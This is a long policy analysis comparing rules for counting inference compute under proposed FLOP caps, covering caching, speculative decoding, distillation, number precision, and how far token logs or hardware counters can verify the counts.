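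FLOPs predict running time reasonably well when arithmetic is the bottleneck, as in an efficiently run prefill, but poorly in most decoding. Dehghani and colleagues are right that no single measure is enough. For an inference cap, however, predicting time may matter less than having a number that both parties can reproduce, and running time is much harder to reproduce than a FLOP count.

### What stays fixed

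Anyone who uses the same model, exact sequence of tokens and formula will calculate the same model FLOPs. For the running example, the result is 9.9 × 10¹⁵, counting each of the 48,500 tokens once and including attention. A different chip, a busier server, more draft guesses or Strassen's method would change the executed FLOPs but not the model FLOPs.

The number is the operation count for a reference algorithm that the formula assumes, with one pass per token and ordinary matrix multiplication. It isn't a minimum, since Strassen's method could go below it, and it isn't a measurement of any machine. For standard attention, counts then differ only by convention, such as whether to halve the attention term. For newer designs, someone has to choose the reference algorithm first. The usual attention term of 4 × layers × width × context length doesn't match any of the four orders for latent attention,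 and the largest count among them is 127 times the smallest.

The agreement also has to specify the tokens, because the task doesn't determine them. If a near-tie or a random draw leads to a 21st call, the same formula gives 7.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs for the same question instead of 6.8 × 10¹⁵, excluding attention.

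## How do existing counting rules treat reused, wasted and low-precision work?

Most existing rules for counting operations apply to training and don't explicitly cover cached prefixes or rejected guesses. Extending their reasoning to inference gives different counts for the same task. For the 20-call agent task on a stack that doesn't reuse caches between calls, one reading gives 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and another gives 8.3 × 10¹⁶.

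In its 2024 brief *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, advises developers on how to count compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that parts of this advice would let developers hide much of their work from regulators.

Two laws set thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to count them. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models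 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a proposal to halt the development of superintelligence that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs but not restrict inference, so people could keep using existing models. The paper also acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities.

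### Repeated and shared work

The Forum leaves recomputation out of the count because the extra operations only save memory and don't make the model more capable. The Commission likewise says developers need not include "recomputation of activations to save memory".

This reasoning fits a repeated prefill well. The stack repeats the work only because it didn't keep the results in memory, and repeating it doesn't improve the reply. If the Forum's rule were extended to inference, it would count each token of the agent task once, however often the stack processed it. The total would be 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs with or without prefix caching.

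The exclusion leaves out at most a quarter of the executed work in training, but 92 percent of it in inference for the agent task when nothing is reused between calls.

Casper and colleagues want to count all the computation a developer uses. They include multiplications by zero, which are common in some training methods, because the hardware performs them even if the final model didn't need them in theory. They argue that excluding recomputation and discarded branches would let developers strategically omit substantial parts of the process. They give no example of a developer abusing the recomputation rule in particular, and developers could gain only a limited amount from doing so in training.

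The objection is stronger for inference. A hardware counter records a repeated prefill the same way as a first one, so an auditor who wants to subtract the repeats has to see the prompts or trust the provider's labels, and a provider could label new work as repeated. But counting everything makes a user's total depend on pauses and on other people's traffic.

The table shows the agent task under both approaches, excluding attention. The last row uses five guesses per round, an acceptance rate of 0.8 and a 3.5-billion-parameter draft model.

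| What the stack does | Repeated and discarded work excluded | All executed work counted |
|---|---|---|
| Full reuse of caches | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| No reuse between calls | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Full reuse, with speculative decoding | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 8.0 × 10¹⁵ |

A cache hit adds no new operations under either approach, but someone still has to decide which task the original computation counts toward. The closest parallel in training is a base model that several developers fine-tune. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, so the total for every derived model includes all of the base model's training, even though that training happened only once. The European Commission also includes the computation used to produce existing weights when a developer builds on them.

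By analogy, the FLOPs for a cached prefix would count in full toward every task that uses it. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, this gave a total 26 percent above the FLOPs the hardware performed.

When a company modifies someone else's model, the European Commission looks at the added work instead. According to its *General FAQ*, the company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A similar rule for inference would compare a task's new tokens with its cached ones. So there is precedent both for counting reused work in full and for counting only new work.

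### Rejected guesses and discarded answers

Under the Forum's rule, discarded versions and branches of a model don't count, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. If we treat a rejected guess as a discarded branch, it doesn't count either.

The Commission excludes computation, such as failed experiments, that improved a model only through what people learned from it. It counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training text produced by a model, even if the developer discards that data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to select those 10. The developer can leave out synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

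The Commission departed here from the advice of a study written for its research centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommended excluding the inference used to generate reusable synthetic data, partly to avoid treating developers who generate data themselves differently from those who acquire it elsewhere.

Rejected guesses in speculative decoding probably wouldn't count under the Commission's general rule, which is to count computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. A rejected guess may look like one of the 90 unused samples, because speculative decoding also generates several candidates and keeps some. But the guesses only speed up generation, and the target model could have written the same text without them.

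The 100 samples are more like an agent that writes ten candidate replies in each call and keeps the best. In the running example, this would add 90,000 generated tokens and raise the total from 6.8 × 10¹⁵ to 1.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, not including the work of choosing between replies. The Commission's reasoning would count all ten replies, while the Forum's rule on discarded branches might count only the one that was kept, even though the other nine made a better choice possible. Casper and colleagues' warning about loopholes is convincing here, since a provider could improve its answers with operations that aren't counted.

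Casper and colleagues would count both rejected guesses and unused replies. They count the training of every model when a developer trains several and picks the best, and they don't require an activity to have been necessary for the result. SB 53 refers to the "quantity of computing power" used for training, which seems to include discarded work, though the law doesn't address it directly.

Speculative decoding also involves a second model, called the draft model. The Forum counts models together only if a developer has trained them together at some point. It gives a chat model and a safety filter as an example of separate models, and a draft model trained separately from its target would also count as separate. The target model's count would then omit all the draft model's operations, including those that produced accepted guesses. A draft model trained jointly with its target would count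 as part of it.

Casper and colleagues would exempt a safety filter for a different reason. They leave out activities that only reduce risks to society, to avoid discouraging such work. A developer would have to justify the exemption in an itemized report that others could audit. Exempting an 8-billion-parameter filter that reads the agent task's 48,500 tokens would leave out 7.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or 11 percent of the task's total.

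### Idle chips and error margins

A count can also include operations that never happened. The Forum allows developers to estimate training compute by multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed, although it considers a formula based on the model's architecture more precise. Erben and colleagues report that large training runs typically reach 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, so this method overstates their compute by a factor of about two to five.

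The error is much larger in single-user decoding. By the earlier estimate, two H100s take 10.3 milliseconds per token, or 103 seconds for the 10,000 tokens of the agent task. At their combined peak of almost 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, this would count as about 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, while the decoding takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵.

The Commission avoids this by also multiplying by utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve:

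operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization.

However, its annex doesn't specify whether utilization includes repeated work. If a provider measures everything the chips do, the formula gives 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the agent task without reuse between calls. Counting from the architecture and leaving out repeats gives 6.8 × 10¹⁵. The Commission says recomputation "need not" be included, so it seems to accept either approach. In training, the two approaches differ by at most a third.

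Erben and colleagues recommend making both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and taking their harmonic mean. They cite a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates in which the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4. If poor caching during inference made the two estimates differ by a factor of twelve, their average would match neither the necessary work nor the executed work.

The allowed margin of error also differs. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, while the Commission accepts an overall error of up to 30 percent of the reported estimate. In the textbook version of speculative decoding, the discarded target passes add 13 percent to the agent task, which is within the Commission's margin but not the Forum's. The version that checks 5.2 tokens for each one it produces far exceeds both margins.

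Leaving out attention would also cause an error larger than both margins, since attention adds about 45 percent to the agent task's FLOPs. A footnote in the Commission's annex suggests that attention is negligible if a model has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. A 70-billion-parameter model would meet that condition at any context length well below 840 billion tokens. The condition appears to be a mistake, because the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the guidelines cite, compares the context length with the model's width, which is 8,192 in the running example.

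### The teacher's training

The European Commission explicitly excludes the computation used to train a teacher model for distillation. It counts the teacher's forward passes if they generate training data that isn't publicly accessible. The Forum's brief doesn't mention distillation, but a teacher and a student that were never trained together would be separate models under its rule.

Casper and colleagues include the teacher's training in a distilled model's count because the student's capabilities depend on it. They point to DeepSeek-V3, whose reported development cost of less than $6 million excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which it was partly distilled. They argue that if a law allowed such exclusions, developers would move as much work as possible into the exempt part.

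They exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets from others for free, because it is often impossible to find out how much computation went into these and everyone else can use them too. But they suggest counting resources that the same developer released shortly before, for example within six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and then leave its training out of the count.

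Suppose a developer pretrains the 70-billion-parameter teacher and the 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens each, then distils the teacher using 3.2 billion generated tokens, as in the earlier example. The developer keeps the teacher's outputs private.

| Part of the student's development | FLOPs | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the student | 7.2 × 10²³ | counted | counted |
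| Generating the teacher's outputs | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | counted | counted |
| Training the student on them | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | counted | counted |
| Pretraining the teacher | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | not counted | counted |
| Total | | 7.2 × 10²³ | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |

The same student therefore has almost ten times as much training compute under one rule as under the other. Erben and colleagues leave open how to attribute a teacher's work. They distinguish reusable text from probabilities or other internal outputs that the student learns from directly, which are harder to treat as ordinary data.

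None of these rules divides training among the tasks that a finished model performs. If the student completed ten billion tasks like the running example, each task's equal share of the teacher's pretraining would be 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, nearly as much as the 7.8 × 10¹⁴ that the student uses. With a million tasks, the share would be 6.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Nobody knows the final number of tasks while the model is still in use.

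### How much should a 4-bit operation count?

The Forum and the Commission both count an operation the same regardless of its precision. The Forum reasons that the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues add that models trained with equal FLOPs but different precision differ only marginally in capability.

The Forum and SB 53 both explicitly include integer operations; SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, and the Commission's annex says to count these equally, "independently of floating-point precision". A literal reading would exclude most of the arithmetic on a stack that converts 4-bit weights to integers.

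Even when operations in every number format count equally, the format affects an estimate based on chip-hours. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, using the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilization of 50 percent. At the same utilization, 8-bit training would have given 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, because the chip's 8-bit peak is about twice as high. A provider who estimates from chip-hours must therefore know the format, or the count could be off by a factor of two.

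US export controls on advanced chips weight operations by their length in bits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines a chip's total processing performance as its peak operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. If an operation multiplies two numbers of different bit lengths, the rule uses the longer one.

An H100 gets nearly the same score for 16-bit and 8-bit operations because it performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. This makes the score useful for comparing chips, since a manufacturer can't change it much by advertising a different format. But the score is based on a chip's peak speed, so it doesn't measure how much work the chip did for a particular task.

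Export controls took the length of numbers into account long before AI chips. A report from NIST, the US standards institute, describes one measure, the Processing Data Rate, as essentially a bit processing rate that covered both fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic. A later measure also took short numbers into account. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced that later measure because it couldn't keep up with changes in computer design and didn't adequately distinguish ordinary systems from specialized vector computers. The new formula counted only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, so the agent task's 16-bit or 4-bit arithmetic would count as zero.

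Weights can also reflect how useful an operation is rather than how many bits it handles. One proposal defines a "standard FLOP", in which a multiplication counts as 0.7 in the 4-bit format NF4, 1.0 in FP8, 1.2 in FP16, 1.3 at 32 bits and 1.33 at 64 bits. These weights are a starting point, to be adjusted using evidence such as training runs that differ only in number format. The proposal also counts everything in a computation's causal history, including models that generated some of the training data.

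The table applies these rules to the agent task, with full reuse of caches and without attention. Additions have the same weight as multiplications.

| Rule | 16-bit weights and arithmetic | 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 4-bit weights and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations equal | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Weighted by bit length (16-bit = 1) | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ |
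| Standard FLOPs | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Floating point of 64 bits or more only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle column shows why a rule has to refer to the precision of the arithmetic, not of the model file. Software normally uses NF4 only to store weights, so a weighting factor of 0.7 for an "NF4 multiplication" could apply to an operation the chip performs in 16 bits.

Weighting by bit length roughly tracks how much hardware capacity an operation uses, but it is a poor measure of how much the operation contributes to the answer. In the tests described earlier, a 32-billion-parameter model lost only 2.3 percentage points on average with everything in 4 bits, so counting its operations at a quarter of their 16-bit weight would greatly understate their contribution. A 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 10.3 points, which makes it harder to defend counting its 4-bit and 16-bit operations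 equally.

### Counting everything behind an answer

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who wants limits on both training and inference, defines how to count computation for both in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025). He starts with the "compute causal graph" of an output, the set of all computations whose results could have changed that output. If an input came from an AI model, the graph also includes the computations that produced it. The graph stops where a human has made a significant change to the input.

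He uses this graph to define three quantities:

- Training Compute is everything in the causal graph of a trained model, including data preparation and fine-tuning.
- Output Compute is everything in the causal graph of a particular output, including the Training Compute of every model involved.
- Inference Compute Rate is the growth in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

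A cached prefix belongs to the Output Compute of every reply that uses it, no matter who ran the prefill or when, because different keys and values could have led to a different reply. Poor caching still raises the count. Without reuse between calls, each of the 20 prefills affects that call's reply, and each reply becomes part of the next prompt. All 20 prefills are then in the final answer's graph, and the task contributes 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs instead of 6.8 × 10¹⁵.

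Both numbers are tiny compared with the model's Training Compute. If the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its Training Compute is at least 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, almost a billion times what the task adds with full reuse. If the agent reads a web page that another model wrote and no human significantly changed, Output Compute also includes that model's training. Output Compute is therefore a poor measure of the work done for a single task.

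Only some of the work on a rejected guess is in the graph. Suppose the draft model proposes "The", the target model rejects it, and the stack then draws "Paris". The draft model's choice is in the graph because a different guess could have led to a different reply. The target model's probabilities for that position, which it calculated by processing the previous token, are also in the graph. The target model also processed "The" to predict the token after it, but the stack discarded that prediction. Changing that prediction couldn't have changed the reply, so this token pass is outside the graph. The same is true of all 6,260 or so discarded target passes in the running example with five guesses per round.

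Aguirre separately excludes trained models that people try and discard based on human judgment. This exclusion doesn't cover rejected guesses, because a program discards them, but the causal test already leaves out most of the work on them.

For a distilled model, Training Compute includes the training of the teacher, so the teacher's training counts toward every output of the student. It does not affect the Inference Compute Rate, because it is part of the Output Compute for both the current token and the next one and cancels out when we subtract one from the other. A prefix that is already in the cache cancels out in the same way.

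Speculative decoding raises the rate of computation. Two H100s decoding for one user perform about 1.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. With five guesses per round, a negligible draft model and an acceptance rate of 0.8, they perform six times as many, or about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. If only the computations in the causal graph count, the rate is about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, because they produce 3.69 times as many tokens per second as without speculative decoding.

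Aguirre suggests a third approach, approximating the rate for steady inference as the cluster's total speed. For the two H100s, this could mean the speed they actually reach or their peak of almost 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His proposed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s therefore also needs a rule for discarded work and idle capacity.

### The rules compared

In the table, "stated" entries come directly from the text, and "inferred" entries extend its wording or reasoning to inference. The export-control measure rates chips, so it applies only to precision.

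| Rule | Cache hit | Rejected draft token | 4-bit operation | Teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Original computation counts once (inferred) | Not counted (inferred) | Same as 16-bit (stated) | Not counted (inferred) |
| European Commission | Original computation counts in each task (inferred) | Probably not counted (inferred) | Same as 16-bit (stated for floating point) | Not counted (stated) |
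| Casper and colleagues | No new operations to count (inferred) | Counted (inferred) | Same as 16-bit (inferred) | Counted, unless the teacher is a free open model from others (stated) |
| SB 53 (California Legislature) | Original computation counts in each task (inferred) | Counted (inferred) | Same as 16-bit (inferred) | Not counted (inferred) |
| Total processing performance (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Not applicable | Not applicable | A quarter of a 16-bit operation (stated) | Not applicable |
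| Standard FLOP | Original computation counts (inferred) | Unclear | 58 percent of a 16-bit operation (stated) | Counted (stated) |
| Output Compute (Aguirre) | Original computation counts (inferred) | Target model's pass not counted (inferred) | Not specified | Counted (stated) |
| Inference Compute Rate (Aguirre) | Not counted (inferred) | Not counted by the definition, but counted if the cluster's speed is used (inferred) | Not specified | Not counted (inferred) |

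## What can a cap on inference FLOPs bound?

A cap on executed FLOPs bounds the arithmetic that chips perform while a task runs. It doesn't bound earlier computation that the answer relies on, such as filling stored caches, training a teacher model or writing notes the night before. Under a cap of 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a provider could run the 20-call agent task on a stack that reuses caches between calls, but not on one that recomputes the context at every call, even though both write the same text.

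| How the task runs | FLOPs without attention | FLOPs with attention | Relative to the cap, with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model, no cache | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2,700 times |
| Same model, cache inside each call only | 8.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 5.4 times |
| Same model, full reuse | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 9.9 × 10¹⁵ | 49% |
| Full reuse, speculative decoding with five guesses | 7.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.12 × 10¹⁶ | 56% |
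| Full reuse, 5.2 tokens checked for each one produced | 1.27 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ | 95% |
| 8-billion-parameter student, cache inside each call only | 9.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 74% |
| Student, full reuse | 7.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7% |

The rows with speculative decoding leave out the draft model's operations. Even without these, a stack that checked six tokens per token produced, instead of 5.2, would use 2.07 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs and exceed the cap. Its users would get the same text as before, but sooner.

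The student without reuse between calls uses more FLOPs than its teacher does with full reuse. Ranking the two by executed FLOPs would therefore wrongly suggest that the student is more capable.

The cap also limits how long a task can run. Suppose the agent keeps going in the same pattern, writing 500 tokens per call and receiving 1,500 tokens of tool results between calls. If we leave out attention FLOPs, 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs cover about 143,000 token passes, which is enough for 67 calls with full reuse but only 8 without it. If we include them, the cap allows 36 calls with full reuse and 7 without it.

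Breaks between calls can also push a user over the cap. If the user takes a long break before the 5th, 10th, 15th and 20th calls and the cache expires each time, the stack has to reprocess a total of 126,000 old tokens. Excluding attention, this raises the total from 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which is within the cap, to 2.4 × 10¹⁶, which exceeds it.

### Which changes loosen the cap?

Some ways of serving a model allow more output under a cap on executed FLOPs, and others allow less. The figures below exclude attention FLOPs and compare the 70-billion-parameter model with and without each method.

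| Change | Executed FLOPs for the task | Output | Effect on the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing caches between calls | Fall 12-fold | Same, apart from rounding | Looser |
| Speculative decoding | Rise by 13 to 87 percent | Same distribution | Stricter |
| Using the 8-billion-parameter student | Fall almost ninefold | Different | Looser |
| 4-bit weights and arithmetic | Stay about the same | Slightly different | None, if every operation counts equally |
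| Writing notes before the task starts | Move out of the count | May differ | Looser |

A technique's effect on the output doesn't predict its effect on the FLOPs counted against the cap. Caching lowers the count and speculative decoding raises it, though neither changes the text. Distillation also lowers the count, but it changes the model. If the student reused all cached computation and attention FLOPs were ignored, it could attempt the whole task 25 times within the cap. If each attempt independently had a one in five chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 99.6 percent. Somebody would still have to identify the successful attempt, which would use up much of the saving if the task were hard to check.

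### What a provider near the limit would do

A provider close to an executed-FLOP cap could switch off speculative decoding, but the user would wait longer. At the speeds measured in the *SpecPilot* tests, the agent would take 200 seconds instead of 24 to write its 10,000 tokens.

Slower decoding wouldn't necessarily save electricity. Without speculation, the stack reads about three times as many bytes of weights for a single user, and moving those bytes also takes energy. A regulator who capped FLOPs to reduce power use could therefore get fewer operations but more memory traffic.

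The cap also encourages longer storage, since keeping a cache in memory uses no FLOPs. In the *TraceLab* logs of coding agents, keeping caches for an hour instead of five minutes would have cut prefill about fourfold, but would have used more memory. Providers already choose lifetimes in this range. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation gives 5 to 10 idle minutes for caches in memory, with a maximum of an hour, and longer retention for newer models. A tight cap would give providers a reason to buy memory they would otherwise consider too expensive.

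A provider can also respond to the cap by redefining the task. On the stack without reuse between calls, the 20 calls together take 8.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, but the largest takes only 6.8 × 10¹⁵. If the provider declares each call a separate task, every call passes. A per-task cap therefore needs a rule for when a task begins and ends, such as counting all calls that share a history as one task.

### Work done before the question arrives

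The provider can also do part of the work before the task begins. A model usually starts reasoning only when it receives a question together with its context, such as a codebase, but the context is often available earlier, while the model is idle. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) describes a method in which the model reasons about the context in advance and produces a processed version of it. The model then answers from the processed version, and can reuse it for other questions about the same material, which spreads the preparation over all of them.

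Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model prepares for the agent task by reading the first prompt's 10,000 tokens and writing 100,000 tokens of analysis, of which the provider keeps 5,000 as notes. The preparation takes 110,000 token passes, or 1.54 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs excluding attention. If the notes let the agent finish in 10 calls instead of 20, its final context is 33,500 tokens long, including the notes, and the task takes 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

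A meter that starts with the user's question records 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, less than a quarter of the cap. Preparation and task together take just over 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which would exceed the cap. In this example, a provider could write ten times as much preparatory analysis without changing the recorded figure.

The preparation can get around the cap, but it also saves compute. Each question takes 2.1 × 10¹⁵ fewer FLOPs with the notes than without them, so by the eighth question the savings have made up for the FLOPs used in preparation. A rule that counted all of the preparation against the first user would discourage this saving. Dividing it among the questions avoids that problem, but the operator can't calculate the shares until the last question, as with a shared prefix.

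### What could a cap measure instead?

A cap could limit the number of operations the hardware performs for a task, a figure calculated from the task's tokens, or the speed of the machines.

| | Executed FLOPs per task | Model FLOPs from a token log | Hardware FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds fixed | Arithmetic between the task's start and end | Tokens multiplied by the cost of each one under a stated formula | Arithmetic per second, for all tasks together |
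| Evidence | Hardware counters and the stack's internal logs | Token log, model identity and formula | Number, type and connections of the chips |
| Better caching | Allows longer tasks | No effect if the formula counts each token once | Allows more tasks per second |
| More rejected guesses | Leaves less room | No effect | Leaves less room if the chips are busy |
| Smaller student | Allows longer tasks or more attempts | Same | Allows more tasks per second |

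### A cap on executed FLOPs

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small, auditable processor to AI chips, inside an enclosure that reveals or resists tampering. The processor would check claims about how someone uses the chip, and could sign the result without revealing the model or the data. It could draw on the chip's hardware performance counters, which can include FLOP counts, as well as the chip's memory, network traffic and power use, and the programs sent to it. To cheat, someone would have to falsify several of these consistently.

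Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once manufacturers started work on chips with built-in checks, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace others in frontier development. Signed records from existing secure processors could be available sooner, but they offer less protection against someone who can open the machine.

Counting operations on a chip still doesn't assign them to a task. A chip that decodes for 64 users performs one large matrix multiplication for all of them, and a counter records only the total. The provider has to divide that total using the serving stack's own log of how many tokens each user had in the batch and how long each context was. The sum of the per-task figures can then be checked against the counter. If the figures for 100 agent tasks add up to 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and the counters record 8.0 × 10¹⁷, the provider has left something out, perhaps the rejected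 guesses and the draft model.

Petrie and Aarne also sketch a way to count earlier work, in which each chip would keep a running tally of the operations on every chip whose results could have influenced its data. They designed this for large training runs, where a developer might otherwise present one run as several unrelated ones. For the agent task, the tally would include the operations that produced a stored cache or last night's notes. It would also include the training behind the model's weights, at least 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the agent's own work would be a negligible share of the total. An inference meter would have to count the training of the weights separately from the other earlier work that the task uses.

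To prevent developers from passing off earlier results as outside data, Petrie and Aarne suggest an audited explanation of the data's origin or a delay before anyone may use it. A three-month delay would seriously hinder a developer who wants to continue a training run from a saved copy. It would hinder preparation for inference much less, because a legal code or an equipment manual is often still useful three months later.

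The strongest reason to reject a cap on executed FLOPs is that two identical tasks can fall on opposite sides of it because someone else's request evicted the cache that one of them would have used. A provider therefore can't promise a customer in advance that a job will be legal. A regulator could instead apply the cap to the average over many tasks, where differences in caching largely even out. But an average would still allow a very large individual task. If 999 tasks use 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs each, the thousandth can use 1.3 × 10¹⁹ and the average will still be 2 × 10¹⁶. The regulator would need a second, much higher limit for any single task.

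### A cap on model FLOPs

If the formula counts each token of the agent's history once, the task takes 9.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, including attention, and stays within the cap on every stack in the opening table that runs the 70-billion-parameter model. If the formula counts the full prompt again at every call, the total is 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and exceeds the cap on all of them. The provider and the customer get the same result as each other under either rule, and they can calculate it before the task runs if they agree on a maximum number of tokens.

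Much of the evidence already exists. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of deployed models, based on the documentation for Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI as of May 2026. Commercial products supported fifteen of them, including two kinds of token accounting. Anthropic's usage records, for instance, list new input tokens, tokens written to the cache, tokens read from it, output tokens and the share of output used for reasoning.

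Ansari considered accounting for the draft models in speculative decoding as a further candidate, but dropped it because no provider offered draft-model work as something a customer could pay for or monitor. Ansari required evidence from a provider as well as an academic source. OpenAI's Predicted Outputs comes close, but the customer supplies the predicted text. So the records customers receive today support a cap on model FLOPs much better than one on executed FLOPs.

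For the running example, the records would show 580,000 prompt tokens and 10,000 output tokens in total. With full reuse, 541,500 of the prompt tokens would appear as cache reads. Because this agent only ever adds to its history, an auditor could count each token once from the last call's record, which shows 48,000 prompt tokens plus 500 written. Subtracting cache reads from the total would not work for a stack without reuse, which reports none. For an agent that deletes old messages or starts sub-agents, the auditor would need a log with a fingerprint of each block of text to recognise repeats.

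The records depend on the provider's honesty. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a model used but shows customers only a summary of the reasoning, so customers can't check the count. A provider might also generate ten candidate replies and log only the best. Or it might claim to run the 8-billion-parameter student while running the teacher, which would make the reported FLOPs almost nine times lower than the actual FLOPs. Statistical tests such as the one in *Model Equality Testing* could detect the switched model, but not the unlogged replies.

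Ansari makes a similar distinction between having a product and being able to rely on it. None of the twenty mechanisms was rated adequate against a provider with a state's resources. The ratings are one person's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven he checked.

Model FLOPs can differ from the number of operations the hardware performs. On a stack that doesn't reuse computation between calls, the provider performs eleven times as many operations as the formula gives. This is a serious problem if the cap is meant to limit electricity use or demand for chips, but it matters less if the cap is meant to limit what a model can achieve by working longer.

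Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give a reason to cap inference FLOPs. A developer could train a model below a legal compute threshold and recover the lost ability by using more inference. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times as much inference usually makes up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute. For maths and coding, inference can replace even more training, but this takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much. The recovered ability comes from longer reasoning and more attempts, which a complete token log records, and not from processing old prompts again.

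A cap on model FLOPs becomes looser as models improve, but not as the stack improves. If a new 8-billion-parameter model can do what used to take 70 billion parameters, every task takes almost nine times fewer FLOPs under the formula. The same per-task cap then permits harder tasks than it did when the regulator set it.

### A cap on hardware speed

In *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting inference to 10²⁰ FLOP/s and the total computation that goes into any output to 10²⁷ FLOPs. He wants to prevent runaway development of superintelligence, so a 20-call agent task is far below the scale he has in mind. But the task helps show what the rate limit doesn't restrict.

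A cluster that performed 10²⁰ useful operations per second could complete about 1,200 such tasks per second without reuse between calls, 14,700 with full reuse, and 129,000 with the student, excluding attention. The hardware and the speed limit are the same in all three cases. The speed limit also doesn't limit the total FLOPs a single task can use. In one day at that speed, a task could use 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, more than the whole training run of the 70-billion-parameter model.

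The evidence is simpler than for the other designs because an inspector can count chips. A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed, or about 50,000 at their rated 8-bit speed, so the rule has to specify the number format. It also has to specify whether the limit applies to rated or actual speed. A limit on rated 8-bit speed allows about 25,000 pairs of H100s, each decoding for one user, while a limit on actual speed allows more than 7 million such pairs, because single-user decoding leaves nearly all of the arithmetic capacity idle.

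Aguirre would require closer verification for tightly connected clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which he puts at roughly 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. Chips could exchange data only with others on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. They could also need new permission to keep running after a set amount of time or number of FLOPs or tokens. He argues that only the few large companies that make the relevant chips would have to cooperate, and that the telemetry needn't include data or models.

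Providers already cap rates for commercial reasons, but in tokens rather than FLOPs. Ansari lists limits for Anthropic's customers that range from 30,000 input tokens per minute, for some models in the lowest tier, to as many as 10 million in the highest. Processing 10 million tokens per minute with a 70-billion-parameter model, without caching, would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, less than a four-thousandth of Aguirre's limit.

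Aguirre acknowledges the main weakness of a speed limit, which is that better algorithms could make a lower limit necessary or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant. He cites a study in which reaching a given accuracy in image recognition took 2.5 times less computation each year, and he concedes that a limit wouldn't remain useful for long if the most capable AI systems improved as fast. He answers that the limit can be lowered over time and that even a temporary one allows time to develop better rules. That is a reasonable defence of an emergency measure, but a weaker defence of a ten-year contract between two companies.

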